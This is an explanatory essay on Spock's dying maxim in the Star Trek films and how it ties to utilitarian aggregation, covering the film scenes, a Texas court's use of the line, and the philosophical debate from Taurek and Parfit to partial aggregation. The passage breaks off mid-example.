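# Spock's sacrifice and "the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few"

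## What Spock says and does, and how the next films answer him

"The needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few, or the one" comes from *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*, the science fiction film that Nicholas Meyer directed and Paramount released in June 1982. Spock and James T. Kirk speak the sentence between them as Spock is dying. Spock is an officer of the starship Enterprise, and Kirk is his commander and closest friend. Spock is half human and half Vulcan, and Vulcans try to live by logic rather than feeling. He has just walked into a chamber full of lethal radiation to save the ship, and he gives Kirk this sentence (from here on, "the maxim") as his reason.

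Outside the films, the maxim has become a popular shorthand for utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counted equally. A page about the film on Scalar, an academic publishing platform, describes the line as an echo of utilitarian ideas. Finding that total requires what philosophers call aggregation, which means combining different people's gains and losses into one sum that then decides what to do. The characters never use either term, but the maxim comes up four times over three films, with something different at stake each time.

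### A command first, then a life

Spock first states the principle when little is at stake. He is captain of the Enterprise, which is on a training cruise with a crew of cadets, and Kirk, now an admiral with a desk job, is aboard as a passenger. A garbled call comes in from a research station, and Starfleet, the service they belong to, wants the ship to investigate. Kirk goes to Spock's quarters, where Spock urges him to take command. Kirk hesitates because he doesn't want to displace a friend, but Spock answers that he has no ego to bruise. He thinks Kirk should never have accepted promotion, because commanding a starship is his "first, best destiny," as Memory Alpha, the fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia, quotes the line. In any case, Spock says, logic dictates that the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few, and Kirk adds, "Or the one."

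The blog Reflections on Film and Television (2024) interprets Kirk's addition as an attempt to tease a reaction out of a man who doesn't show emotion. That seems right, since the "one" here is Spock, and he stands to lose only the captaincy of a training ship.

Another early scene prepares for Spock's death more directly. The film opens with the Kobayashi Maru test, an unwinnable simulator exercise in which a cadet must decide whether to enter forbidden territory to rescue a stricken ship. The cadet, Saavik, attempts the rescue, runs into three enemy cruisers and loses her ship. Kirk tells her that how one faces death matters as much as how one faces life, though he himself took the test three times and beat it only by reprogramming the simulator.

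The villain is Khan, a genetically engineered tyrant whom Kirk marooned on a planet fifteen years earlier. He escapes, seizes a starship called the Reliant and steals the Genesis Device, a machine that makes a dead world habitable but would wipe out whatever was on a living one. When Spock explains this, Dr. McCoy, the ship's physician, reacts with horror. Spock replies that he "was not attempting to evaluate its moral implications," as quoted in Shmoop's *Star Trek II* study guide. Spock will soon justify his own death by logic, but here he treats logic and moral judgment as separate. Kirk has already offered a sacrifice much like Spock's. After Khan's first attack cripples the Enterprise, Kirk asks Khan to take him prisoner and spare the crew. Khan accepts but also demands everything on Genesis, and Kirk uses the negotiation to stall until he can fire back.

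In the climactic battle, Kirk disables the Reliant inside a nebula. The fight has knocked out the Enterprise's main power, and radiation has flooded the compartment that houses the warp drive, which carries the ship faster than light. Khan, maimed and dying, sets Genesis to detonate, which will reorganize all the matter in the nebula, including both ships. The explosion is three minutes away, according to Shmoop, and the Enterprise can only move slowly without the warp drive.

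Without orders, Spock leaves the bridge unnoticed while Kirk is busy with the retreat. According to Shmoop's summary, he has worked out that someone must enter the radiation to restore the engines, and that only he has both the strength and the technical knowledge. If no one goes in, the explosion will kill everyone aboard, including Spock.

In the engine room, McCoy blocks Spock's way and says no human can tolerate the radiation in the chamber. "As you are so fond of observing, Doctor, I'm not human," Spock answers, in Shmoop's transcription. McCoy still refuses to let him pass. Spock pretends to give in, then knocks him out with a nerve pinch, a Vulcan grip on the neck and shoulder. He touches the unconscious doctor's face in a mind meld, a telepathic joining, and says, "Remember." Then he puts on protective gloves and enters the chamber. McCoy, awake again, and Scott, the chief engineer,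 shout at him to get out. Spock keeps working until the engines come back, and the Enterprise escapes just ahead of the blast, which condenses the nebula into a new planet.

Kirk thinks Scott has done it and calls down to congratulate him. McCoy answers and tells him he had better come. Kirk sees Spock's empty chair and runs to the engine room, where McCoy and Scott have to hold him back because opening the chamber would flood the room with radiation. Spock, blinded, feels his way to the transparent wall. He tells Kirk not to grieve, because what he did is logical. "The needs of the many outweigh," he begins, but he can't finish. Kirk supplies "the needs of the few," and Spock says, "Or the one."

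Memory Alpha and Shmoop agree on who speaks each part of the maxim. In Spock's quarters, Spock named the few and Kirk threw in the one. At the glass, Kirk names the few and Spock adds the one, and Kirk's earlier joke now literally describes what is happening in front of him. Spock then tells Kirk that he never took the Kobayashi Maru test until now, and asks what he thinks of the solution. Kirk can't reply. Spock tells him that he has been, and always will be, Kirk's friend. Then he gives the Vulcan farewell, "Live long and prosper," and dies.

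### How the scene came about

Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock, had no plans to return after the first Star Trek film, and the producer Harve Bennett left the character out of his outline for the second. Forgotten Trek's *Writing The Wrath of Khan* says the screenwriter Jack B. Sowards told Bennett to offer Nimoy a death scene about a third of the way into the film. Nimoy couldn't resist. Bennett compared the planned shock to the early murder of Janet Leigh's character in *Psycho*. After the script leaked and fans complained, successive drafts moved the death toward the end of the story.

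In Sowards's draft of February 1981, as Forgotten Trek describes it, Spock already gives his life to restart the engines. He does it in time for Kirk to fight the Reliant, and there is no doomsday device counting down. The finished film makes the choice much starker by weighing Spock's life against the lives of everyone else on the ship.

Meyer joined the film when the effects company needed a script almost immediately and the latest draft, by another writer, had dropped Khan. He, Bennett and the producer Robert Sallin went through all the drafts and listed what they liked. Meyer then used the list to write a new screenplay in twelve days, without pay or credit. It is therefore unclear who wrote the maxim. Sowards has the only screenplay credit. Meyer insisted that he never went back to the old scripts and that everything had to be in his own language, which would suggest that he wrote the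 line. But he also said that an item on the list might be as small as a line of dialogue, so the maxim could have come from anyone who had worked on a draft.

The crew shot the death over three days on a closed set. Meyer wanted it to be permanent. Nimoy, who had enjoyed the filming more than he expected, asked whether they could leave Spock a way back, and the mind meld with McCoy provided one. Test audiences reacted badly to the death and the bleak ending. Over Meyer's objections, Bennett softened the ending with a shot of Spock's casket on the new planet and a closing monologue in Nimoy's voice. The released film therefore hinted that Spock's death might not be final. Within days of the opening, Paramount told Bennett to start on a sequel.

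### The reversal

Bennett wrote *Star Trek III: The Search for Spock* (1984) and Nimoy directed it. The film begins with the damaged Enterprise returning home and McCoy behaving strangely. Spock's father, Sarek, tells Kirk that a dying Vulcan passes on his katra, his living spirit. Recordings from the engine room show that Spock left his with McCoy. Sarek wants Spock's body and katra brought to Vulcan, and Kirk swears to do it.

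Kirk's aim at this point is more modest than the film's title suggests. Reflections on Film and Television describes Kirk and his officers as giving up everything on the off chance of saving Spock's life, but in Memory Alpha's account of the plot, Kirk sets out to bring peace to Spock, who is dead, and McCoy, who is suffering. McCoy will die if he goes on carrying Spock's katra, so Kirk is taking these risks for two people rather than "the one." He learns that Spock is alive only when he reaches the Genesis planet, where the device has regrown Spock's body as a child without a mind.

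Kirk first asks permission, but his superior, Admiral Morrow, refuses and warns him that he will wreck his career. Kirk then breaks McCoy out of custody and steals the Enterprise. He tells his officers that he can't ask them to go any further, but they refuse to stay behind.

A Klingon commander named Kruge, who wants the Genesis device as a weapon, is holding three prisoners at the Genesis planet: Saavik, the young Spock and David Marcus, Kirk's son. To force Kirk to surrender, Kruge orders his men to kill any one of them. A guard picks Saavik, but David throws himself at the guard, who stabs him to death. Kirk pretends to surrender, lures a Klingon boarding party onto the Enterprise and blows up the ship with the party on it. "My God, Bones. What have I done?" he asks McCoy as the wreck burns overhead. According to Memory Alpha, Bennett's first drafts did not include the destruction of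 the ship. He and Nimoy added it later to make Kirk give up more for the rescue, because they felt the story lacked a dramatic life-or-death decision.

On Vulcan, Sarek asks the priestess T'Lar to reunite Spock's katra with his body. She tells him that this is not logical. He asks her forgiveness and says his logic is uncertain where his son is concerned. The rite takes all night and endangers McCoy as much as Spock, but McCoy agrees to it. Afterward Sarek begins to thank Kirk, who interrupts to say he did what he had to do. "But at what cost?" Sarek asks. "Your ship. Your son." Kirk answers, "If I hadn't tried, the cost would have been my soul." Shmoop's *Star Trek III* guide adds Kirk's career to these losses and interprets his reply to mean that abandoning a friend would have violated who he was. Kirk speaks only of what he would have become by staying home, without claiming that the trade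 was a good one or weighing Spock's life against the others.

Then Spock, alive but barely remembering anyone, stops in front of Kirk. He says his father told him that Kirk came back for him, and he asks why. Kirk answers, "Because the needs of the one outweighed the needs of the many."

The exact verb in Kirk's answer is uncertain. Memory Alpha has "outweighed" in its list of quotations and "outweigh" in its plot summary, and Movie Mistakes' *Star Trek III* page also has "outweigh." In the past tense Kirk is explaining one decision about one friend, while in the present tense he seems to be stating a general rule, and a strange one, since hardly anybody believes that one person's needs generally come before those of a crowd. The past tense fits the scene better because Spock has asked about something Kirk did. The film does not address whether Kirk was right to do it. Spock responds by repeating,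 almost word for word, what he said through the glass about being Kirk's friend, and then asks whether the ship is out of danger.

Studio executives had wanted to drop this ending, revive Spock in the sick bay of the captured Klingon ship and end the film with a short scene. Nimoy argued for the Vulcan sequence because he thought watching Spock try to remember his friends, among his own people, would move the audience.

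### Spock hears the objection

In *Star Trek IV: The Voyage Home* (1986), Spock, who benefited from Kirk's answer, now faces it as a question. The revised shooting script, *Star Trek 4 The Voyage Home* (Bennett and Meyer, 1986), dated March 11, opens in the crew's third month of exile on Vulcan. Kirk faces nine charges under Starfleet regulations. When Sarek defends him before the governing council, the Klingon ambassador protests: "Personal bias! His son was saved by Kirk!" Kirk and his officers vote unanimously to go home and take their punishment.

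Spock has been retraining his memory at a bank of computers. He quickly answers questions on chemistry, law and three-dimensional chess, then gets stuck on the last one, which is about how he feels. His human mother, Amanda, comes in, and he tells her that he is going to Earth to testify. She hopes he is doing it for friendship, but he says he is going because he was there. So she asks him whether the good of the many outweighs the good of the one, and he says, "I would accept that as an axiom."

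Amanda concludes that, if so, he is alive because of a mistake by his "flawed, feeling, human friends," who gave up their futures because the good of the one mattered more to them. Spock can either give up the axiom or agree that his friends should have left him where he was, and he keeps the axiom. "Humans make illogical decisions," he says, and his mother agrees that they do. In the script, he cocks his head, baffled. The wording has also changed slightly, from "needs" to "good," which makes the principle broader. A need is something a person can't easily do without, while almost any benefit counts as part of someone's good.

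The second half of Spock's answer comes much later in the film. An alien probe is boiling away Earth's oceans, and the crew has traveled back to the twentieth century to fetch humpback whales, the only creatures able to answer its signal. Just as the ship regains full power, Kirk learns that the whales are already gone from their tank. He then hears that Chekov, one of his officers, is in emergency surgery at a San Francisco hospital and will probably die. McCoy wants to rescue him, which means getting past police guards and perhaps losing more of the crew while everyone on Earth depends on them.

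Kirk asks Spock what he thinks. Bennett and Meyer note in a stage direction that Kirk has already made up his mind. Spock says that they must help Chekov. Kirk tests him by asking whether that is the logical thing to do. Spock says no, but it is the human thing to do. He hasn't taken back what he told his mother, and he still thinks logic is against the rescue, but he votes for it anyway. Kirk pauses, says "Right," and starts working out how to get into the hospital.

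## The maxim as a summary of utilitarianism

The bioethics news site BioEdge published *That eminent utilitarian Mr Spock* the week Leonard Nimoy died in February 2015. The article describes the philosopher Peter Singer as perhaps the most influential utilitarian alive, but only because Nimoy had just died. It reprints Spock and Kirk's exchange through the glass as "a classic statement of the fundamental utilitarian principle."

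Philosophers who write about Star Trek have applied the utilitarian label more carefully. In a 2016 chapter on utilitarianism and Star Trek, Greg Littmann points out that most utilitarians think happiness is the only thing good in itself. That makes Spock an odd representative, because many Vulcans think people would be better off without emotions, a view Littmann expects utilitarians to find baffling. He also notes that utilitarian duty extends to friends and family, while Star Trek's heroes generally put personal loyalty ahead of public duty.

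In *The Ethics of Star Trek*, Judith Barad and Ed Robertson credit Spock with a "Stoic utilitarianism," a phrase Marsalek quotes in *The Ethics of Star Trek by Barad & Robertson*, a 2001 review for *Philosophy Now*. The phrase describes Spock's reserved manner well, since the ancient Stoics taught mastery of the passions. But the two theories conflict, because the Stoics thought virtue was the only true good, while utilitarians care about virtue mainly for what it does for people's well-being. Barad and Robertson don't think the original series as a whole is utilitarian. They find its moral foundation in Aristotle's ethics of character, combined with duties that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them.

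The idea is much older than Star Trek. The blog Starrigger mentions that people have traced it to Aristotle and to the Gospel of John, where the high priest Caiaphas argues that one man should die rather than the whole nation perish. Others compare it with Plato, who wanted the happiness of the whole city rather than of any one class. But Plato and Aristotle were writing about the good of a city, while utilitarians add up only the well-being of individuals.

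### The maxim in a Texas court

The best-documented serious use of the maxim comes from a lawsuit over asbestos. John Robinson worked with asbestos insulation in the US Navy between 1956 and 1976 and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. In 2002, he and his wife, Barbara, sued twenty-one companies. One was Crown Cork & Seal, a bottle-cap maker that had never been in the insulation business itself but had bought a majority of the Mundet Cork Corporation, which had an insulation business, in 1963. Mundet sold that business within ninety days, but Crown became responsible for Mundet's liabilities when the two companies merged in 1966. Crown had paid about $7 million for Mundet and, by May 2003, over $413 million in settlements, according to the Texas Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Robinson v. Crown Cork & Seal Co., Inc.* (Hecht, 2010).

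In June 2003, while the Robinsons' suit was pending, Texas capped the liability of companies in Crown's position at the value of the business they had absorbed. For Crown, which had absorbed Mundet, the cap was about $57 million in 2003 dollars. Crown had already paid several times that, so the cap eliminated the Robinsons' claim against it. The trial court dismissed the claim, and John Robinson died a few days later. Barbara Robinson argued that lawmakers had no right to change the rules for a pending suit, because the Texas constitution forbids retroactive laws.

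Crown's side could cite the interests of many people. The company had about 1,000 employees in Texas and about as many retirees. Wainwright's dissent, which would have upheld the law, cites a nationwide study of asbestos litigation that counted sixty-one bankruptcies and between 52,000 and 60,000 lost jobs. Robinson and other plaintiffs like her were on the other side, and they could still sue the remaining defendants. Several of those defendants had already settled with Robinson for a total of $859,067.

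The court nevertheless ruled for Robinson by six votes to two, as SCOTXblog's *Six merits decisions (including the Robinson asbestos case); an improvident grant* (2010) reported. Hecht concedes that it is "tempting to think" the burden on plaintiffs is light compared with the benefit to Crown, its workers and the state. But he thinks the constitution bans retroactive laws partly to prevent that weighing unless the reasons are compelling, particularly when only a few people stand to lose. He found no compelling reasons here. The legislature had made no findings about the public benefit, and when asked which manufacturers the bill would protect, its sponsor could name only Crown.

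Justice Don Willett agreed with the result and wrote separately about the police power, a state's general authority to make laws for public health, safety and welfare. He traced that power to a "credo," which he gave in Spock's words without "or the one." He remarked that the maxim "rings utilitarian and Dickensian (not to mention Vulcan)," and cited *The Wrath of Khan* in a footnote, which Above the Law's *Legal Citation of the Day* (2010) reprinted. The footnote explains the Dickens reference. Spock gives Kirk a copy of *A Tale of Two Cities* for his birthday, and the film quotes the novel's opening and closing passages. The comparison is loose, since Dickens's hero, Sydney Carton, goes to the guillotine in place of one other man.

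After quoting the maxim, Willett spends the rest of the passage limiting it. In the long extracts in *Don't Mess with Texan Liberty* (Blackman, 2010), he says the state may use its police power only out of "urgency, not expediency," meaning that some danger to society must make collective action imperative. Lawmakers decide whether a measure is desirable, and courts decide whether the constitution allows it. A law that burdens a constitutional guarantee needs a convincing justification and must intrude on private rights as little as possible.

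Later in his concurrence, Willett condenses this into a short test. The legislature may ask for private sacrifice if the public good outweighs it, the burden is as small as possible, and public necessity amply justifies it. Applying the maxim directly to each law would require only the first condition, but Willett requires all three. So although he takes the maxim to be the source of the state's power, he doesn't let it decide the case.

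A utilitarian might have reached the same verdict for a different reason. People plan their lives around settled rules, and everybody would be less secure if a legislature could rewrite those rules after the fact for a well-connected company. A firm ban on retroactive laws might therefore produce more total well-being, even if a particular retroactive law would do more good than harm. But this argument involves weighing a whole constitutional practice, whereas Spock's maxim seems to suggest weighing one decision at a time, though it doesn't specify which approach to use.

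### Counting heads and adding up needs

The maxim has another ambiguity, which arises even in a single decision. It could mean that when two groups have conflicting needs, one should favor the larger group. Or, if one takes "outweigh" seriously, it could mean that one should add up the needs on each side and favor the side with the larger total.

Suppose n people each have a need of size w, and m people each have a need of size v. A person counting heads favors the first group whenever n is greater than m. A person adding up needs favors it only when

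n × w > m × v.

If a doctor can treat either five people with sprained wrists or one person who will otherwise die, counting people favors the five. But if a sprained wrist counts as 1 unit of need and a death as 100, adding up needs favors the dying patient, 100 to 5. In general, the two methods disagree when one group is n times as large as the other, but each person in the smaller group has more than n times as much need as each person in the larger one. Here the larger group has five times as many people, but the dying patient's need is a hundred times as great as each of theirs.

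The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that one scale can measure everyone's needs, which some critics deny. But few people need precise figures to see that the doctor should save the life. If the maxim meant that the larger group's needs always come first, this case would refute it.

Utilitarians add up needs because they care about how well people's lives go. The number of people matters to them because each additional person has some well-being at stake, and someone with very little at stake adds very little to the total. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its classic form, proposed measuring pleasures and pains by their intensity, duration and certainty, among other criteria listed in Thompson Rivers University's *Utilitarianism*. The number of people affected, which Bentham called "extent," was only one item on his full list.

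This also addresses a common complaint about the theory. TheCollector's *Why Utilitarianism Might Not Be as Fair as It Seems* warns that numbers alone can mislead, since a law might make most people better off but ruin the lives of others. That is a good reason not to govern by headcount, and a utilitarian would agree and give the ruined lives their full, very large weight. The complaint still has force if the majority's gains are large or numerous enough to exceed those losses. With the figures above, 101 sprained wrists would outweigh the death, and many people who accept the doctor's choice in the first case will object to that conclusion.

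The best-known slogan for utilitarianism, "the greatest good for the greatest number," combines the goal of producing the most total good with the goal of benefiting the most people, and a single choice can't always achieve both. Suppose a town can fund either a program that gives ten people 3 units of benefit each or one that gives four people 10 units each. The first helps more people, but the second does more good, 40 units against 30, so the slogan doesn't determine which to choose. Late in life, Bentham dropped "the greatest number" because he saw that a bare majority could gain at a minority's expense and leave the community less happy overall.

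The maxim can cause the same confusion, since "the many" and "the few" are words about numbers. Utilitarians have to emphasize "needs" and "outweigh", which suggest weighing needs rather than counting people. The film doesn't force a choice between these readings, because everyone on the Enterprise, including Spock, needs to stay alive. When all the needs are equal, w and v cancel out and the larger group always has the larger total.

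Even on the better reading, the maxim covers only part of utilitarianism. It compares two groups, while a utilitarian is supposed to compare every available course of action, including any that would meet both groups' needs. It also leaves out what makes something a need and why needs matter. And some philosophers who call themselves utilitarians reject aggregation. In *Just Better Utilitarianism*, Häyry argues that the traditional counterexamples give good grounds for rejecting the classical, aggregative theory, and defends a version that doesn't aggregate. Häyry acknowledges that this version can't settle conflicts between people's basic needs, so it couldn't have told Spock what to do.

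### The case for the maxim

The argument for the maxim starts from equality. Suppose two swimmers are stranded on separate rocks as the tide rises, and a lifeboat can reach only one rock in time. Nothing distinguishes the swimmers, so neither has a better claim to rescue. If a second swimmer then joins the one on the left rock, and the crew still regard the two rocks as exactly balanced, her life has made no difference to what they ought to do. She could fairly object that it would have made a difference if she had been there first, and that arriving second doesn't make her life worth less. So her life must count for something. If it counts as much as each of the others, there are two equal claims on the left and one on the right, and the crew should go left.

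In this argument, the lone swimmer's life has the same weight as each of the others', and the crew saves the other two because there are more of them. To save him instead, the crew would have to give his life more weight than the others', and they would owe the other two an explanation. The maxim is most persuasive in cases like this, where the needs are equal and everyone's count the same. The principle has also had radical political consequences. According to a textbook page from Achieving the Dream, an American education nonprofit, utilitarianism supplied arguments for abolishing slavery and for ending inequalities between the sexes.

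Another argument applies to needs of different sizes. *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, a chapter of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, includes the "veil of ignorance" among its headings. The idea is that people should choose as if they didn't know which of those affected they would be. Suppose each of the doctor's six patients has an equal chance of being any of the six. If the doctor leaves the wrists untreated, each patient has a five-in-six chance of losing 1 unit, for an average loss of about 0.83. If the doctor leaves the dying patient untreated, each has a one-in-six chance of losing 100, for an average loss of about 16.7, so all six would choose to save the life.

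These averages are the two totals, 5 and 100, divided by six, so anyone who chooses behind the veil by average loss will always choose the option with the smaller total loss, as a utilitarian would recommend. The economist John Harsanyi developed this line of thought in the 1950s. It makes choosing by the total look like something each person would have agreed to out of self-interest. Critics of aggregation question whether a gamble that someone would have accepted can justify a loss to the person who actually bears it.

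### Spock's appeal to logic

Neither argument is quite what Spock offers. In his quarters, he tells Kirk that logic "clearly dictates" the maxim, and he gives no further reason. Armstrong, in *Spock's Illogic*, takes him to task for this in the *Objective Standard*, a journal devoted to the philosophy of Ayn Rand. Logic, Armstrong writes, requires some evidence for a claim like that, and Spock just asserts it. He doesn't explain which many and which few he means, on whose scale the one outweighs the other, or why that group's benefit is the proper one to pursue. Armstrong concludes that the maxim is an arbitrary assertion and a restatement of utilitarianism, which he considers baseless. (He defines the theory as serving "the greatest good for the greatest number," so he inherits the slogan's confusion.)

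He is right about logic in the strict sense. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but it can't derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The engines are down, one officer can repair them, and everyone will otherwise die. Even together, these facts don't entail that anyone ought to do anything.

The gap is easy to fill, though, with three premises: equal needs count equally no matter whose they are, the needs on each side add up, and one ought to meet the larger total when one can't meet both. Together with the facts about who needs what, these entail that the larger total should prevail. They also answer most of Armstrong's questions, since "the many" and "the few" are whoever the decision affects, and nobody's needs get extra weight on the scale. Spock's "logic dictates" then makes sense as shorthand from someone who takes those premises for granted.

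In *The Voyage Home*, Spock calls the principle an axiom, which is a starting point for reasoning that has not been proved. "Axiom" is a fairer description of the maxim's status than the one he gave Kirk two films earlier.

So the argument has to move to the premises, where Armstrong is in the same position as Spock. He argues that logic instead dictates that if human beings want to live and be happy, they must pursue the values that make this possible. That may well be true, but it only concerns means to an end. To conclude that Kirk was right to go after Spock because of Spock's immense value to Kirk, Armstrong needs a further premise, that a person's own life and values are the proper standard for what he should do. A utilitarian can reject that premise just as Armstrong rejects Spock's. *Arguments for Utilitarianism* acknowledges this at the start: "You cannot prove a moral theory." Someone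 can always reject the premises if they are willing to accept what follows from doing so.

Logic can still partly support the maxim, because it demands consistency. According to Achieving the Dream, John Stuart Mill thought that both logic and morality required one person's happiness to count as much as another's. If I think my broken leg is a reason for others to help me because it hurts, I can't consistently deny that your equally painful broken leg is a reason to help you. An egoist can escape by denying that his pain gives other people any reason to help him, but most people don't want to go that far. Consistency therefore gives considerable support to the premise about equal weight. It gives much less to the premise that needs add up, because a person can grant that your pain matters exactly as much as mine without granting that our two pains together make a larger one that somebody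 ought to prevent.

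## The objection that needs cannot simply be added up

Many philosophers accept that everyone's needs count equally but deny that different people's needs can be added together. The best-known version of this objection comes from John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner 2023) illustrates it with a trip to the dentist. An unpleasant hour there makes sense because it saves you from worse pain later. Utilitarians reason about a whole society in much the same way, accepting a loss to some people for a larger gain to others. But at the dentist, the person who suffers also benefits, whereas a person who suffers for someone else's gain gets nothing in return.

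Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons," a distinction philosophers now call the separateness of persons. Robert Nozick argued that a person used for someone else's benefit gets no larger good in return, and that "his is the only life he has."

The standard utilitarian reply is R. M. Hare's. He argued that caring about someone means wanting their life to go well, so caring equally about everyone means giving everyone's interests equal weight, which is what utilitarians do. They can do this without imagining society as one giant person. Chappell and Meissner add that an uncompensated loss can't be wrong in itself, or it would be wrong to tax the rich to help people in need. Rawls's own theory of justice often requires the wealthy to bear such losses.

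A related worry is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner imagine a woman with two poisoning victims and enough antivenom for one. She sees that total happiness will be the same whichever one she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her indifference is a mistake, but Chappell argues that utilitarianism doesn't imply it. Each victim's happiness is a separate good, so she should feel torn and regret the death she couldn't prevent. A larger benefit can outweigh a loss without canceling it. If that is right, Spock gives Kirk poor advice when he says that the sacrifice was logical and so Kirk shouldn't grieve.

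Hare shows how someone could start from equal concern for everyone and conclude that needs should be added up, but not that equal concern requires this conclusion. John Taurek thought equal concern supported tossing a coin to decide whom to save.

### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagines that he owns a small supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think Taurek should save the five. He would rather flip a coin, which gives each of the six a fifty percent chance, and he would do the same if David were up against fifty people instead of five.

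People usually defend saving the five by saying that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" Each death, including David's, is worse for the person who dies, but nobody loses five lives. Similarly, many people having minor headaches doesn't mean that anyone has a migraine. If Taurek could save either five or one of six equally valuable objects from a fire, he would save the five because together they are worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what their losses mean to them, and each loss means the same to its victim however many others there are.

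Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek sees no reason why a third party shouldn't be free to side with David too.

This gives Taurek an answer to the lifeboat argument, in which a second swimmer on the left rock was supposed to break the tie. He can say that she counts, since she gets the same chance as the others and the crew must pick up both swimmers if it goes left, but that her arrival doesn't break the tie. Some ties survive an improvement to one option. Someone torn between careers in art and journalism, for example, may still be torn after the newspaper offers slightly more money. But an extra life is a much bigger addition than a small raise, and many people will find it hard to believe that it doesn't break the tie.

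In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) uses an example with three patients to show that the view also has a logical drawback. Aaron and Alex need half a dose each, and Betty needs a full one. For Taurek, saving only Aaron is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. It seems to follow that saving only Aaron is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. But that would mean letting Alex die for nothing, which Taurek agrees is worse. Muñoz concludes that Taurek must give up transitivity, the rule that if one option is no worse than a second, and the second is no worse than a third, then the first is no worse than the third. He thinks the view can still hold without this rule if an outcome has a separate score for each person instead of one overall score.

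### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) argues that a total amount of suffering makes sense even if no one feels that total. Suppose I will have fifty headaches over my life. I may reasonably decide that they would be worse than one migraine, because I would suffer more altogether, even though I would never feel them all at once. If "more suffering" makes sense there, it should also make sense when fifty people have one headache each.

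Parfit attributes the opposing view to C. S. Lewis, who wrote that if two people in a room each have a toothache, no one suffers twice the pain. Parfit asks why Lewis didn't also require a sum of suffering to be felt at a single moment. A long illness would then be no worse than its worst moment, which nobody believes.

That refutes the claim that such totals are meaningless, but it doesn't prove that they matter morally. Parfit treats these as separate questions. Taurek could grant that there is more pain when a million people are in pain than when one person is, and still insist that this is no worse. Parfit knew of nobody except Lewis who agreed with that view.

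Parfit also rejects the argument from David's ownership of the drug. Most people think you may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life. This permission is "agent-relative," meaning you have it because the arm is yours. A bystander who must choose between your arm and the stranger's life should save the life. So David may keep his own drug, but a stranger holding it should give it to the five. Parfit thinks equal concern means saving more people: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He agrees that there is something to be said for equal chances, but thinks the extra lives outweigh it.

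Taurek read his answer to Parfit at a conference, but it was published only in 2021, decades later and long after his death. The draft paper *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, which cites work from as late as 2025, develops a comparison from it. Sprinting ability, unlike weight, can't be added across people. If you run a hundred meters in nineteen seconds and I take twenty, we have no combined ability to compare with Usain Bolt's. The draft suggests that the moral importance of what happens to people may not add up either, since other traits that depend on a person's outlook, such as curiosity, don't seem to.

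The comparison does show that being able to rank people on a scale doesn't guarantee that we can add them up on it. But Parfit's headaches are a problem for the comparison, because headaches add up within a single life, whereas running a sprint twice doesn't make me twice as fast.

### The transmitter room

The case against adding is stronger when the losses are unequal. T. M. Scanlon gave the standard example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football game that many people are enjoying. Nearly everyone thinks the station should help Jones, whatever the size of the audience. Someone who adds up gains and losses can't agree that the size of the audience is irrelevant. If Jones's hour of pain is a million times as bad as one viewer's disappointment,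 the disappointment of more than a million viewers outweighs it.

A defender of the maxim might reply that nobody *needs* to watch football. That fairly defends Spock's sentence in *The Wrath of Khan*, but in *The Voyage Home* he accepts that the "good" of the many outweighs the good of the one, and the viewers' pleasure is part of their good. The example also works with slight needs. Most people would still help Jones if doing so gave each viewer a mild headache instead of interrupting the game.

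Parfit suggests that we can still add up needs, and that perhaps we favor Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers and helping people who are badly off deserves extra weight. Chappell and Meissner report a test he proposed, in which the smaller benefits go to the worse-off. Suppose we can give either five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer or fifty more years to one adult. The adult would gain the most, yet choosing the adult would be very strange. So small benefits to people who are badly off do seem to add up. But if the extra weight given to Jones is finite, a large enough audience will still outweigh him.

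Utilitarians tend to respond by questioning the intuition. People can't picture very large numbers, so a million viewers feel much like a billion. Parfit also argued that refusing to add can leave everyone worse off. In his example, a community of just over a million people must choose, for each member in turn, between giving that person one more year of life and giving everyone else one more minute. A year for one person seems far more important than a minute each for any number of others. But a year contains 525,600 minutes, so if the community chooses the minutes every time, each member gains about two years instead of one.

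An opponent of aggregation can accept that result because, over the whole series, each person trades one year for two. That is a good trade for each of them, so there is no need to add across lives. Chappell and Meissner extend the result to a single choice by arguing that its value must equal the average value of the repeated choices, since giving out a minute is worth the same however often it happens. That assumes a minute for each of a million people has a combined value, which is what the opponent disputes.

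### Adding only the serious claims

Partial aggregation is an attempt to accept both that numbers matter in the drug case and that they don't in the transmitter room. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, begins with two common judgments. We should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. He explains both with a principle he calls "Aggregate Relevant Claims," under which we compare each person's claim to help with the strongest claim on the other side, set aside those that are too weak by comparison, and add up the rest.

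Voorhoeve's test, as Hart (2024) summarizes it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, is that a claim is too weak to count against a stranger's if you couldn't permissibly put it first when it was your own. If it would be wrong to save your own finger rather than a stranger's life, then lost fingers don't count against a death. Mann (2026), whose doctoral thesis defends a version of the view, applies the same idea to mild headaches. By the same test, no number of the sprained wrists from earlier could oblige a doctor to abandon the dying patient.

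In 2018 Joe Horton argued that every view of this kind gives inconsistent verdicts. Hart explains the problem using the example of a hospital that can send help to only one ward. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. Help goes to A because fingers don't count against a life. Then a hundred patients who will each lose a limb arrive in A, and five more arrive in B. Hart assumes that four lost limbs matter as much as one death, and two lost fingers as much as one limb.

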